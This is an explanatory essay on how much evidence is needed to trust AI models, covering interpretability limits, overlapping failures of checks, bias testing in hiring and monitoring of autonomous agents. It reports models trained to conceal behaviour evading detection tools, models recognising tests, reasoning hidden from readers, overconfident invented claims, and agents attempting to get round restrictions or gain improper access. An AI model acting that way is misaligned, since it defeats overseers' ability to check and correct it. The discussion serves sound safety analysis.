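In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei came close to arguing that models should not be released until they are better understood. He expected very capable and autonomous systems within a few years and wrote that he was very concerned about deploying them without better understanding how they work internally. He called for faster research and more openness from developers but did not call for a ban.

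Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra passes data through some of its layers repeatedly, which lets a model do more computation without writing out its reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others feared that competitors would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

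Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to hopes like Amodei's in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks that no method of looking inside models is likely to become reliable enough to show that they are safe, and that developers should combine such methods with other imperfect safeguards. On this view, developers who wait for a full understanding could wait indefinitely, even though several partial checks can already catch many faults.

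Multiple checks, like second opinions, are less useful when they miss the same faults. If three methods each miss half of all hidden faults, 12.5% of faults escape all three when the failures are independent, and 50% when the methods all miss the same ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training a model more intensively to conceal its behaviour weakened several kinds of tool at once, which suggests that failures do overlap. Many behavioural tests could likewise miss the same fault if the model recognises that it is being tested.

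The case for combining partial evidence is therefore strongest where people can see the failures and limit the damage, and weakest for a capable agent that might conceal what it is doing. A developer can also make different decisions for different uses. Anthropic, for example, released the same model as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small number of vetted partners.

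### Drafting, hiring and acting alone

Someone who uses a language model to draft a letter can read it before sending it, so they need to know where drafts tend to go wrong, but not why the model chose one phrase over another. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 invented factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall, and that it sometimes stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. A writer who knows this can check the names, dates and figures. Relying on a draft requires stronger evidence if nobody qualified will check it, for example when a patient acts on a draft about medication.

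An employer who screens job applicants with a language model gives an open-ended system a fixed use. The employer can settle the instructions, the model version and the application format, then test that combination like any other opaque model. An intervention test is more informative about fairness than the model's written reasons, which are poor evidence because the hint experiments show that something can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

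Suppose the employer submits 1,000 applications twice, changing only whether the name suggests a man or a woman, and the decision differs for 60 of them. If 45 of those favour the man and 15 the woman, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split this uneven only about once in 10,000 tries. The employer should also submit some applications twice without changes, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. The test does not cover other clues to an applicant's sex, such as a sports club or a gap in employment. The employer also needs to repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model. A rejected applicant who wants to contest the decision needs reasons that have passed this kind of test, even if the model's own explanation sounds convincing.

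An agent that acts unsupervised on computer systems needs the most evidence, because its tasks vary and it can do harm before anyone reads its output. Good results in simulations are necessary, but the model may recognise a simulation, so monitoring real use is also essential. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools outside the company. In internal monitoring of Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of outputs, all aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, an operator with five million outputs a week could see up to 500 such attempts.

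Monitoring also helps much less when the agent can take irreversible actions. An operator can restore a changed file from a backup, but cannot recall a leaked password or, in many cases, a payment. Until someone shows that the available checks would catch an agent that hides what it does, the operator has good reason to withhold the access that irreversible actions require, or to have a person approve each one.
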